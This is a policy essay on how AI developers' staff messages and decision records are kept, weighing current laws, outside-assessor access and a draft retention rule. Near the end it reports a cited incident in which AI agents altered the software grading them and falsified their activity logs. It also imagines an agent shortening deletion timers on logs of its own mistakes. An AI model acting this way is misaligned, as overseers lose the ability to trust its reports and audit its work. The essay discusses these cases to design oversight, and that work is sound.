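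None of these studies measures how candour changes when a company starts keeping its staff's messages. A developer could test this by introducing longer retention in some teams before others and comparing how many safety concerns each team raised. It would need a measure that did not depend on the saved messages, such as confidential surveys or the number of tests reviewers asked to repeat. Otherwise, the teams with longer retention would appear to raise more concerns because more of their messages had survived.

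## What AI laws and outside assessors can reach now

AI developers do not yet face a confidential record-retention rule like the one brokers have. California, New York and the European Union require the biggest developers to write documents about the risks of their models. Their rules on what those developers must keep are much narrower, and none expressly requires saving staff messages about a release.

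Outside evaluators can now see some of the material that these laws let companies keep in-house. A federal investigation has also given two developers a separate reason to stop deleting records.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

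A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

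A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

All of these are duties to create a document. The only express duty to keep anything applies to redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer that redacts a paragraph about a biology test must save that paragraph, but it does not have to save the chat in which two testers argued over whether the test had worked, because the chat was never part of the published document.

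SB 53 gives no official an express right to inspect the unredacted originals of documents that a developer publishes with redactions, though the state attorney general could seek them in a lawsuit. The penalty clause also omits the duty to keep those originals. It allows fines of up to $1 million for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow the company's own framework. A developer that lost its originals would therefore face much less legal risk than a broker that lost a text message.

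Informal messages would matter most under SB 53's ban on false statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose three testers write in chat that the main test of a model was broken, and the next day the company publishes a report calling the model's risk low. The testers' messages would be among the best evidence of whether the company acted in good faith, but SB 53 does not require anyone to keep them.

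The law's incident reports would not replace retained messages. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the state's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The form does not require the kind of detail found in Cruise's messages, which showed that an engineer knew about the dragging by 3:45 a.m.

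### New York's RAISE Act after its amendment

New York's law originally required developers to keep more records. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as it deployed the model plus five years, and to maintain detailed testing records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary from the month the governor signed the law, adds that two state authorities could see the unredacted protocol. The firm also lists an annual independent audit, whose summary report the developer would keep for the life of the model plus five years.

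None of these clauses survived. The governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, in the January print from the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with text that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The only remaining retention duty is the five-year rule for redacted information. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

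California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years. It would also have required the developer to keep dated records of every revision and give the attorney general access.

The abandoned clauses would have helped a later investigator with test results and rule changes. They would have helped little with objections and approvals, because a protocol describes how a company intends to make decisions rather than how it made them in a particular week.

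New York's amended law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and each repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That wording would support a demand for more documents, but probably not an order to save chats, because it does not mention retention.

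### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model, the test results, and the reasons for the main design choices. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, can ask to see the documentation. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy for 10 years after the model goes on the market.

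The Commission can also ask for any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An information request could cover a chat thread that still exists, but the documentation duty does not require the developer to have saved it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for 10 years. The logs record what the AI system did and don't include its makers' discussions with each other. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

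The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a decision record. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. For the most powerful models, signatories write a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would stop holding, and how the company decided to go ahead. They keep documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market, and information about serious incidents for at least five years.

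Signatories also agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so they can show them to the AI Office. If a chief executive approves a release in a one-word text, that text may be the only direct evidence of a key decision, and a cautious company would save it. But a company could probably satisfy the code by writing a short note afterwards, without mentioning who objected. The code applies only to companies that sign it. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

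| Text | What a developer must write | What it must keep | Who may see it | Staff messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Information redacted from published documents, for five years | The public sees the published versions, and state officials receive the summaries and incident reports | No express duty |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The same, for five years | The same, through a new state office | No express duty |
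| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation on design, training and testing | Up-to-date documentation, with the representative's copy kept for 10 years | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No express duty, but the Commission can ask for messages that exist |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Documentation for 10 years, logs for at least six months | National authorities | No, because the logs cover the system's operation |
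| EU code of practice, signatories only | Framework, Model Reports, incident reports | Model documentation for 10 years, incident information for five, and a track of key decisions | The AI Office, with some summaries made public | Possibly, where a message is the only evidence of a key decision |

### Promises in the developers' own frameworks

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable. The promise closely follows the EU code but sets no time limit, so the code's retention periods matter more than the promise's wording.

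The same framework shows why a written justification may not be enough. OpenAI describes the finding on whether a model has reached a risk threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If any score above 60 counted as dangerous, a later reader could check the decision against the score. To check a holistic judgment, the reader needs to know which results the reviewers trusted and which they set aside, and much of that may be in comments and chats.

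OpenAI has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is sensible caution, but a reader would still want to know how many reviewers thought the model had actually crossed it.

After a safety incident, OpenAI "may" carry out a retrospective to document lessons. If it does not, the messages among the people who responded could be the fullest account of what happened.

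Because Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive reviewers' feedback with each Risk Report, several people should have copies of the main objections raised in review. But sending them the feedback doesn't commit anyone to keeping it for a fixed number of years, and the discussion behind it stays in the channels where it took place.

Promises like these now have some legal force. Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act allow fines when a large developer fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. If a company wrote into that framework that it would save all messages in its release channels for five years, breaking the promise could cost it $1 million in California. But both laws let the company decide how much to promise, and a cautious lawyer would advise against volunteering for a duty that competitors have not accepted.

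### METR's access at Anthropic

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using evidence the company had selected. METR said this evidence consisted of existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An outsider working this way learns only what the company thinks to include or what the outsider asks about.

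The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 goes much further. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six members, with company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) describes their access to tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

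The phrase "employee-like" leaves unclear whether METR can read internal chat. A risk team normally works in chat, so nearly equal access probably includes at least some shared channels. It probably excludes most private conversations, because an ordinary employee cannot open a direct message between two executives. Even generous access of this kind would therefore not include the conversations where Cruise's senior leaders first discussed the dragging.

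METR can see much more than it can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can redact non-public information. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

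An assessor who has seen a company's confidential evidence cannot pass it on to a legislature that wants to check the assessor's reading. The UK House of Commons business committee ran into this limit after its chair wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 about METR's report on AI research and development at the company. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not provide the unredacted version or the omitted information, which was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since the report deals with how the company speeds up its research.

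METR's second report that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerned the kind of judgement a decision record should explain. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other non-public data.

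A board member reading this might want to know whether anyone inside Anthropic had made the same argument in July. An assessor who arrived in October could find such an argument only if it had been written down somewhere the assessor could access and had not been automatically deleted.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet this pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers.

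Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest account of its terms. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what they can see:

- a handful of models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI, along with the models' raw reasoning
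- selected tests of how the models behave after training
- many transcripts from earlier training and test runs
- safety case documents, which set out the argument that a model is safe enough

Staff chat is not on the list, and Transluce cautions that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions, so the public would at least learn if OpenAI refused to show it a message thread.

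OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that are only in internal use. The public therefore gets less information about decisions to deploy models internally, which are the hardest deployment decisions to see from outside. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, which should include the material withheld from the public.

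Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which a team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of what Apollo will receive at first, which includes models, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them. The list does not mention chat either.

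In OpenAI's protocols, the "employee discussions" under the heading "Employee discussions and attestation" are conversations that assessors have with staff. Apollo cannot publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the findings.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to speed up a training run. OpenAI might confirm this. If it did not, Apollo would need a system log or some other document from that weekend, such as a message reading "monitor off until Monday." If the message had expired and the log was unclear, Apollo could report only that it had asked for an attestation and had not received one. Requiring confirmation or a document protects OpenAI from mistaken hearsay, which Sutskever's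 memo contained a good deal of, but it also makes surviving written evidence more valuable.

These conversations are useful only if staff feel free to talk, because an assessor who cannot read chat messages depends on people volunteering what was in them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that their dismissal from the company has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. All three had worked on safety there, and two had helped investigate a serious incident. They are describing the effects of their own firing, so their account is not neutral, and it does not measure how many colleagues have stopped speaking up.

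The assignments also limit what the assessors will learn about releases. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. All four assessors are examining models and safeguards, and none has the job of finding out who approved a release and which objections that person had heard.

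### The FTC subpoenas and section 1519

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, has a reason to ask that kind of question. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

A subpoena requires a company to hand over the records it has. It also leaves little doubt that a duty to preserve records has begun, because the company can hardly claim that it did not expect a dispute. The FTC's standard demand requires the recipient to suspend routine destruction of any documents relevant to the investigation, including those the company considers privileged. If the 2026 subpoenas follow that form, the companies that received them must turn off automatic deletion in chat channels about safeguards.

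Stopping the timer saves only the messages it has not yet deleted. Like Google's legal holds, the duty to preserve messages covers only the subject of the dispute. A chat about whether a chatbot's safeguards were ready for customers is very likely relevant, but one about letting a model run experiments inside the company may have nothing to do with consumers, and the company could probably let it expire. The duty ends when the investigation does, unless a lawsuit can reasonably be expected to follow.

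Individuals can also be prosecuted under Section 1519 of the federal criminal code, a 2002 statute against destroying, concealing or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The statute covers acts done in "contemplation of" an investigation, so a person can violate it before any subpoena arrives. Cruise admitted to a charge under this section over its false report to NHTSA.

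Section 1519 therefore covers some deletions that Rule 37(e) does not. An executive who hears that the FTC is asking questions and shortens the timer on a sensitive chat from 30 days to one is taking a serious risk, even if no letter has arrived. An administrator who set the 30-day timer two years earlier for privacy reasons has probably committed no crime, because prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt and routine deletion does not establish it. The section also does not require anyone to create records, so a company whose leaders decide everything by phone has none to destroy.

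### Records that employees bring out

Employees can reveal messages that an assessor or agency would not know to request. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's transparency rules. An engineer outside that group has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's amended act has no equivalent section.

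Large developers must also offer these staff an anonymous internal channel and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person, which would have partly addressed Sutskever's fear of what Altman might do. The channel should therefore create a record of serious objections and bring it to the board. SB 53 sets no retention period for that record.

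An employee who reports a concern can include a message only if a copy still exists. If the message was set to delete after one day and she took no screenshot, she can describe it to the attorney general from memory, but her employer can dispute her account. Similarly, OpenAI and xAI now have to argue over a former finance chief's account of messages that nobody can produce.

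## What a retention rule for AI deployment decisions would need

US brokers must keep their business messages whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. A similar rule for AI developers would have to specify which decisions it covers, whose messages the company saves and who can read them later. Several recent proposals address some of these questions, and a US law on officials' private accounts is a useful model for handling off-channel messages.

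### Existing proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill from July, contains some of the most detailed record-keeping duties. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They would have to keep the full audit report for as long as they have a frontier model deployed, plus five years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed assessor. Both the developer and the assessor would have to keep every assessment report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years.

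A chat message that the assessor relied on would probably count as supporting material. But assessment reports could be six months apart, and the bill does not expressly require the company to save its chats in the meantime. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to keep an audit report or refusing the assessor access, but the list of punishable violations omits the duty to keep supporting materials.

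The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before a new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The act would also bar new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Trahan, one of its sponsors. A state retention rule might conflict with that provision.

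*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record a decision before they act on it. The record would identify who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or reverse it. Staff would later add what happened. The timing matters because a challenge logged afterwards shows only that someone heard it, not that it could have changed anything.

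In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that internal auditors read unredacted minutes of board and committee discussions, including any challenges raised. One test they suggest is looking for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. They also want auditors to see operational communications, which can reveal where staff work around official procedures. Auditors can only read these messages if the company has kept them.

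### A draft rule

The rule below relies on a decision file, one dated folder per deployment decision that holds the evidence, objections, approvals and related messages. The two-day and 180-day periods are judgement calls.

| Clause | Draft |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any proposal to release a frontier model, widen access to it, use it internally for consequential work, or hold it back. The company opens the file with the first test plan. |
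| People | Everyone who tests the model, reviews its risks, approves the decision or can overrule it, including contractors and directors. |
| Messages | The company keeps everything in chat channels about the release. It keeps these people's other work messages for 180 days and moves those about tests, risks, objections, conditions or approval into the file. |
| Channels | Staff discuss the decision only in approved channels, where automatic deletion is off. |
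| Stray messages | Sender and recipient each copy the full exchange into the file within two days, or sooner if it would expire or the approval would take effect. |
| Period | As long as the model is in use, plus five years. If the developer publishes the weights, ten years from that date. If it never uses or releases the model, five years from the decision. |
| Storage | The system logs every addition, change and removal, and someone outside the company holds a value for checking the log. |
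| Access | The board, internal auditors and the regulator can read the file. The public gets a short summary. |
| Legal advice | The company keeps it in a sealed part of the file, with an index. |
| Audits | An outside auditor checks a random sample of decisions and people every year. |
| Penalties | The company is liable for any missing message, but real effort can reduce the penalty to zero. It cannot release a model until the file is complete. |

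### Decisions, people and messages

A rule limited to public releases would miss models that a company uses only in-house, though it would be cheaper. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. Files on models that a company held back would be useful for comparison. If it held back one model over a poor test result and released the next with the same result, the two files should show why the company treated them differently.

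Rosenbacke and colleagues would go much further, because a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. They also want records of earlier choices, such as which evaluations staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. A separate file for each choice would give reviewers too much to read. A single file that starts with the first test plan would cover many of these choices with less paperwork, but it would miss decisions that staff made during training.

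The rule also needs a threshold for small updates. The FRONTIER Act's term "substantial modification" is a sensible starting point. It means a significant change in deployment, such as a new feature, that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that changes that look small, such as relaxing a filter or enabling a new tool, can greatly alter what people can do with the same model. The file should therefore identify the model's settings as well as its version.

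The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) offers a model, called Capstone, for choosing whose messages to keep. A federal agency using it can permanently keep the messages of officials at or near the top and eventually dispose of everyone else's. NARA (2023) extended the approach from email to texts and chats. Software can sort messages by account, so staff don't have to classify each one. The main drawback is that this is likely to capture personal messages too.

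An AI developer should not copy Capstone exactly, because the testers who know most about a model's failures may be junior. Choosing whose messages to keep by their part in the decision would cover these testers. It would also preserve many warnings from other teams, since the company would keep the reviewer's copy when an engineer on another team wrote to a reviewer. A warning between two engineers whom the rule didn't cover would still be lost unless one of them added it to the file.

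Keeping only messages on relevant topics protects privacy better than keeping everything, but someone has to judge each message. The 180-day holding period would give the company time to sort them without storing personal messages for years. Someone outside the launch team should do the sorting, since a manager who wanted the record to look clean could discard the objections.

The rule should cover a thumbs-up when it serves as an approval. NARA tells agencies to consider whether they can capture complete messages, including emojis and images.

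### Approved channels and the 20-day rule

Wall Street's experience suggests that many people will ignore a ban on unapproved apps, so the approved channel has to be about as quick and private as the apps they already like. It can still be encrypted against outsiders as long as the company keeps a readable copy, but the company then has a larger archive to protect from theft.

Some messages will still be sent outside official channels, for example when a director texts from an airport. Since 2014, section 2911 of *Title 44* of the US Code has required federal officials who send a record from a private account to either copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. An intentional violation is grounds for discipline.

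The statute's deadline covers only messages that officials create or send. NARA's *Documenting Your Public Service*, a guide the agency replaced in early 2026, also applied the deadline to messages they receive. This broader coverage is worth copying because a message would then go missing only if both the sender and the recipient failed to forward it.

A 20-day deadline for copying messages is too long for a model launch. A message on a seven-day timer would expire 13 days before the deadline, and the company might release the model before the deadline too. A two-day limit would interrupt people's work more often, but they would still remember what the exchange was about. They should copy the whole exchange with names and times, not just a screenshot of one message.

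### Retention period and storage

The brokers' three-year period would be the cheapest option, but people may use a model for longer than that before anyone discovers a problem. Five years from the decision is simple to administer, but five years from withdrawal fits the risk better. If a company approves a model in January 2027 and withdraws it in June 2029, it would keep the records until January 2032 under the first rule and until June 2034 under the second.

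The retention period for a record should depend on the particular model it concerns. The FRONTIER Act's wording on audit reports refers to any frontier model the developer has deployed, so a company that always had one on the market might have to keep every report indefinitely. Records about models with published weights (the numbers that make a model work) need a separate time limit, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

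Storage that nobody can overwrite gives the strongest protection, but it would also preserve a medical detail or weapon-making instructions that someone copied into the file by mistake. A system that logs changes instead of preventing them would let the company remove such material and record the date, the reason and the two people who approved the removal.

A chain of digital fingerprints can make later tampering evident. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file does. If *fᵢ* is the fingerprint of message *i*, the system computes

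*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *fᵢ*)

where *H* is the fingerprinting function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous value in the chain. If someone alters message 12, its fingerprint no longer matches *f*₁₂. If the person replaces *f*₁₂ too, *h*₁₂ and every later value change. An outside auditor who received the latest value each week would notice the mismatch. The company can still remove a message's text properly, because the chain needs only its fingerprint.

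This protects only messages that someone has copied into the system. Records of reviews need the same protection as records of the decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people understand research that AI has automated, recommends keeping the audit reports and the meeting recordings, transcripts or minutes in tamper-proof storage for a minimum period. An organisation appealing against a finding could then dispute what people had actually said.

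### Access and legal advice

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a workable compromise between publishing every file and leaving access entirely to the company. An outside supervisor reads the full record, and the public learns that it exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Publishing everything would allow the widest scrutiny, but it would expose security details and probably make staff less candid. Company control would avoid both problems, but directors and regulators might never see the file. The public summary would leave out the challengers' names, but colleagues in a small team might still guess who objected, so the rule should also prohibit retaliation.

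Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access. A general auditor could read minutes and policies on ordinary company systems, while a technical specialist would examine dangerous test results in a room with no outside network connection. The same division would suit decision files. Managers should not be able to browse their staff's saved messages, and the system should log everyone who opens a file.

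The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment materials held by the government from public records requests, but the exemption would not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy. Staff should be told this plainly, since a promise of complete secrecy would be false.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which people ask for or give legal advice. SIFMA would exclude brokers' communications with law firms from retention altogether. That exclusion would be simple, but it could encourage people to copy in a lawyer whenever they had doubts about a model. A better rule would require the company to keep the advice but let it withhold the contents. The company would also provide an index of the date, participants and general subject of each communication, so that a regulator could ask a court to check a doubtful claim of privilege.

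The practical result of legal advice often doesn't need to be secret. A lawyer could write one line in the open part of the file, such as "This model needs a safety review before release", and put the legal reasoning in the sealed part. In the US, giving privileged documents to a regulator can waive the privilege in later lawsuits. Congress has protected banks from this waiver when they give documents to their supervisors, and an AI law would need a similar clause.

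### Audits and penalties

Asking staff to certify each year that they followed the rule costs little, but people who ignored it can sign anyway. An outside auditor could instead choose some releases at random, compare the files with the test systems, and interview a random sample of the people involved, which should include executives.

If a share *q* of these people used unapproved apps, and the auditor could always recognise it, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of *n* people would be about 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If 10% broke the rule, an auditor would find at least one of them about 41% of the time by sampling 5 people and about 88% of the time by sampling 20. Real audits would catch fewer because messages expire and people forget or lie. Demanding to inspect private phones would catch more, but it would greatly intrude on people's privacy. An auditor might reserve that for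 cases where one person produced a thread that the other person in it had denied.

The auditor should also look at what the files contain. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number stopped. If a company has 20 releases and no recorded objections, the auditor should ask why, although the releases may have been very easy.

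A safe harbour like SIFMA's would reassure careful companies but make violations harder to prove. The draft instead keeps liability strict and lets the regulator waive the penalty when the company has monitored its staff, reported the loss and fixed the cause. The drawback is that honest companies will sometimes have violations on their record. Deliberate deletion should carry a much larger fine.

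Daily fines suit violations such as refusing an assessor access, where each day of refusal can count under the FRONTIER Act. It is less clear whether a violation "continues" after a message is permanently lost, so a fixed fine for each affected decision would be easier to apply in that case.

Blocking a release until the file is complete may be more effective than any fine, because it gives the people who want to launch a reason to collect the record. An urgent security fix should not wait for paperwork, so the company should have two days after an emergency change to complete the file.

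### Calls, summaries and agents' logs

Recording every call would capture the most about decisions people make aloud, but it would also record a lot of private talk and might discourage questions. A less intrusive option is for one participant to write down the decision, the reasons and any objections the same day, and send the note to the others for correction. Federal agencies already have to document substantive decisions and commitments made orally.

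AI tools now produce many of these notes. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) says that an AI-written meeting summary is likely a federal record if someone circulates it or it serves as the official record of the meeting. A summary that one employee keeps only as a memory aid is likely not one. Prompts and outputs count as records when staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business.

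This test is reasonable for meeting notes. A model-written summary that people relied on belongs in the decision file even if it contains mistakes, because it shows what they read. If a transcript or recording exists, the company should keep that too, so readers can check whether the summary left out an objection. When a lawyer is present, both belong in the sealed part of the file. The law firm Jones Walker notes that AI transcripts can complicate privilege.

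NARA's test works less well for the logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. According to NARA, a log of what employees do with an AI system becomes a federal record if the agency captures and uses it, for example in an investigation, but not just because the agency retains it. An AI developer can't wait until a log is used, because the log may expire before anyone knows there is something to investigate. Gomez and colleagues give an example of an audit finding that a company's standard retention settings had purged important incident data before the investigation.

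Federal rules also allow agencies to destroy "intermediary" records once they have used them to create a later record. Suppose an agent tests a model and writes a one-page summary of the detailed log. If the company treated the log as intermediary, it could delete the log and keep only the agent's account of its own work.

The logs of agents that run safety tests, change safeguards or draft risk reports should count as records as soon as the system creates them. They should include instructions, source material, outputs, messages between agents and any human approval. This could take a lot of storage. A company could limit the cost by keeping full logs for work that feeds into a decision file and deleting other logs after 180 days.

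Agents should not write the only record of what they did. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a mid-2026 incident in which agents at OpenAI altered the software grading them and falsified their own activity logs. They propose that the system watching an agent should write the agent's log. They would also give every agent a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date, which would help an investigator find the person responsible for an agent's work.

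*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses an invented case to show how an auditor can check separate records against each other. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To test a narrower version of the claim, an auditor compares the mail system's log of messages with attachments against another server's log of approvals. The auditor also has to check that the mail log is complete, since the comparison would miss any email not in it. For a safety test, an auditor would similarly compare the plan and the agent's report with a count of runs from the computers that ran them.

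Agents should not be able to change retention settings. An agent could do damage without intending to deceive anyone. If someone told it to cut storage costs, it might shorten the deletion timer on old test logs, including those that recorded its own mistakes. Two people outside the launch team should have to approve any change, and the system should log it. This would slow routine maintenance a little, but staff rarely need to change a retention period in a hurry.

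### An invented launch

The following model launch is hypothetical. On day 1, the test lead writes a plan with 60 safety tasks. On day 3, a tester writes in the office chat that the team has run 40 of them. On day 5, a manager sends the test lead a Signal message telling her to ship anyway. On day 7, the manager signs a memo stating that testing is complete, and the company releases the model. On day 60, the model is involved in a serious incident, and the company's lawyers issue a litigation hold.

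Both chat systems delete messages after seven days, and the test lead reads the Signal message on the day it arrives. The company keeps its formal documents. The lawyers never issue the hold in the first column of outcomes, but they do in the last two.

| Evidence | No rule or hold | Hold alone | Approved-channel capture | Capture plus a decision file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: plan for 60 tasks | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
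| Day 3: office chat about 40 completed tasks | Deleted on day 10 | Deleted on day 10 | Kept | Kept |
| Day 5: Signal message, "ship anyway" | Deleted on day 12 | Deleted on day 12 | Deleted on day 12 | A copy survives if either person adds it to the file |
| Day 7: memo stating that testing is complete | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Day 60: office chat about the incident | Deleted on day 67 | Kept | Kept | Kept |

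A hold alone would show an investigator how staff reacted to the incident but nothing new about the launch. The plan and the memo suggest that the team ran all 60 tasks. Capturing the office chat would reveal that 20 were missing and that the tester knew this four days before the release, but not whether the manager knew.

The Signal message would help with that, but it could still mislead. "Ship anyway" might mean the manager was ignoring the missing tests. It might also refer to a minor bug, or the manager might have had good reason to think the last 20 tasks repeated earlier ones. The full exchange and a written reason in the file would make it easier to tell which of these was true.

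The file could also help before the release. On day 7, whoever checked it would find a plan for 60 tasks and a message about 40. The manager would have to order the other 20 tests or explain in writing why the model was safe enough without them. Running the missing tests might not have prevented the incident, but the company would have deliberately decided whether to run them.

All this depends on people following the rule. If the manager phones the test lead on day 5 and neither writes a note, the investigator has only the records that approved-channel capture would have saved. If the tester also reports the 40 tasks on Signal and nobody copies the message, the investigator has the same evidence about the launch as there would be with no rule.

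A separate log from the test computers, if nobody could edit it, would still show that only 40 tasks ran, but not who knew. Signed statements that the file is complete would give a regulator something to act on if a copy of the Signal message later turned up, perhaps on a former employee's phone. But if the manager and the test lead both keep quiet and the message expires, an auditor may find nothing wrong with the file.
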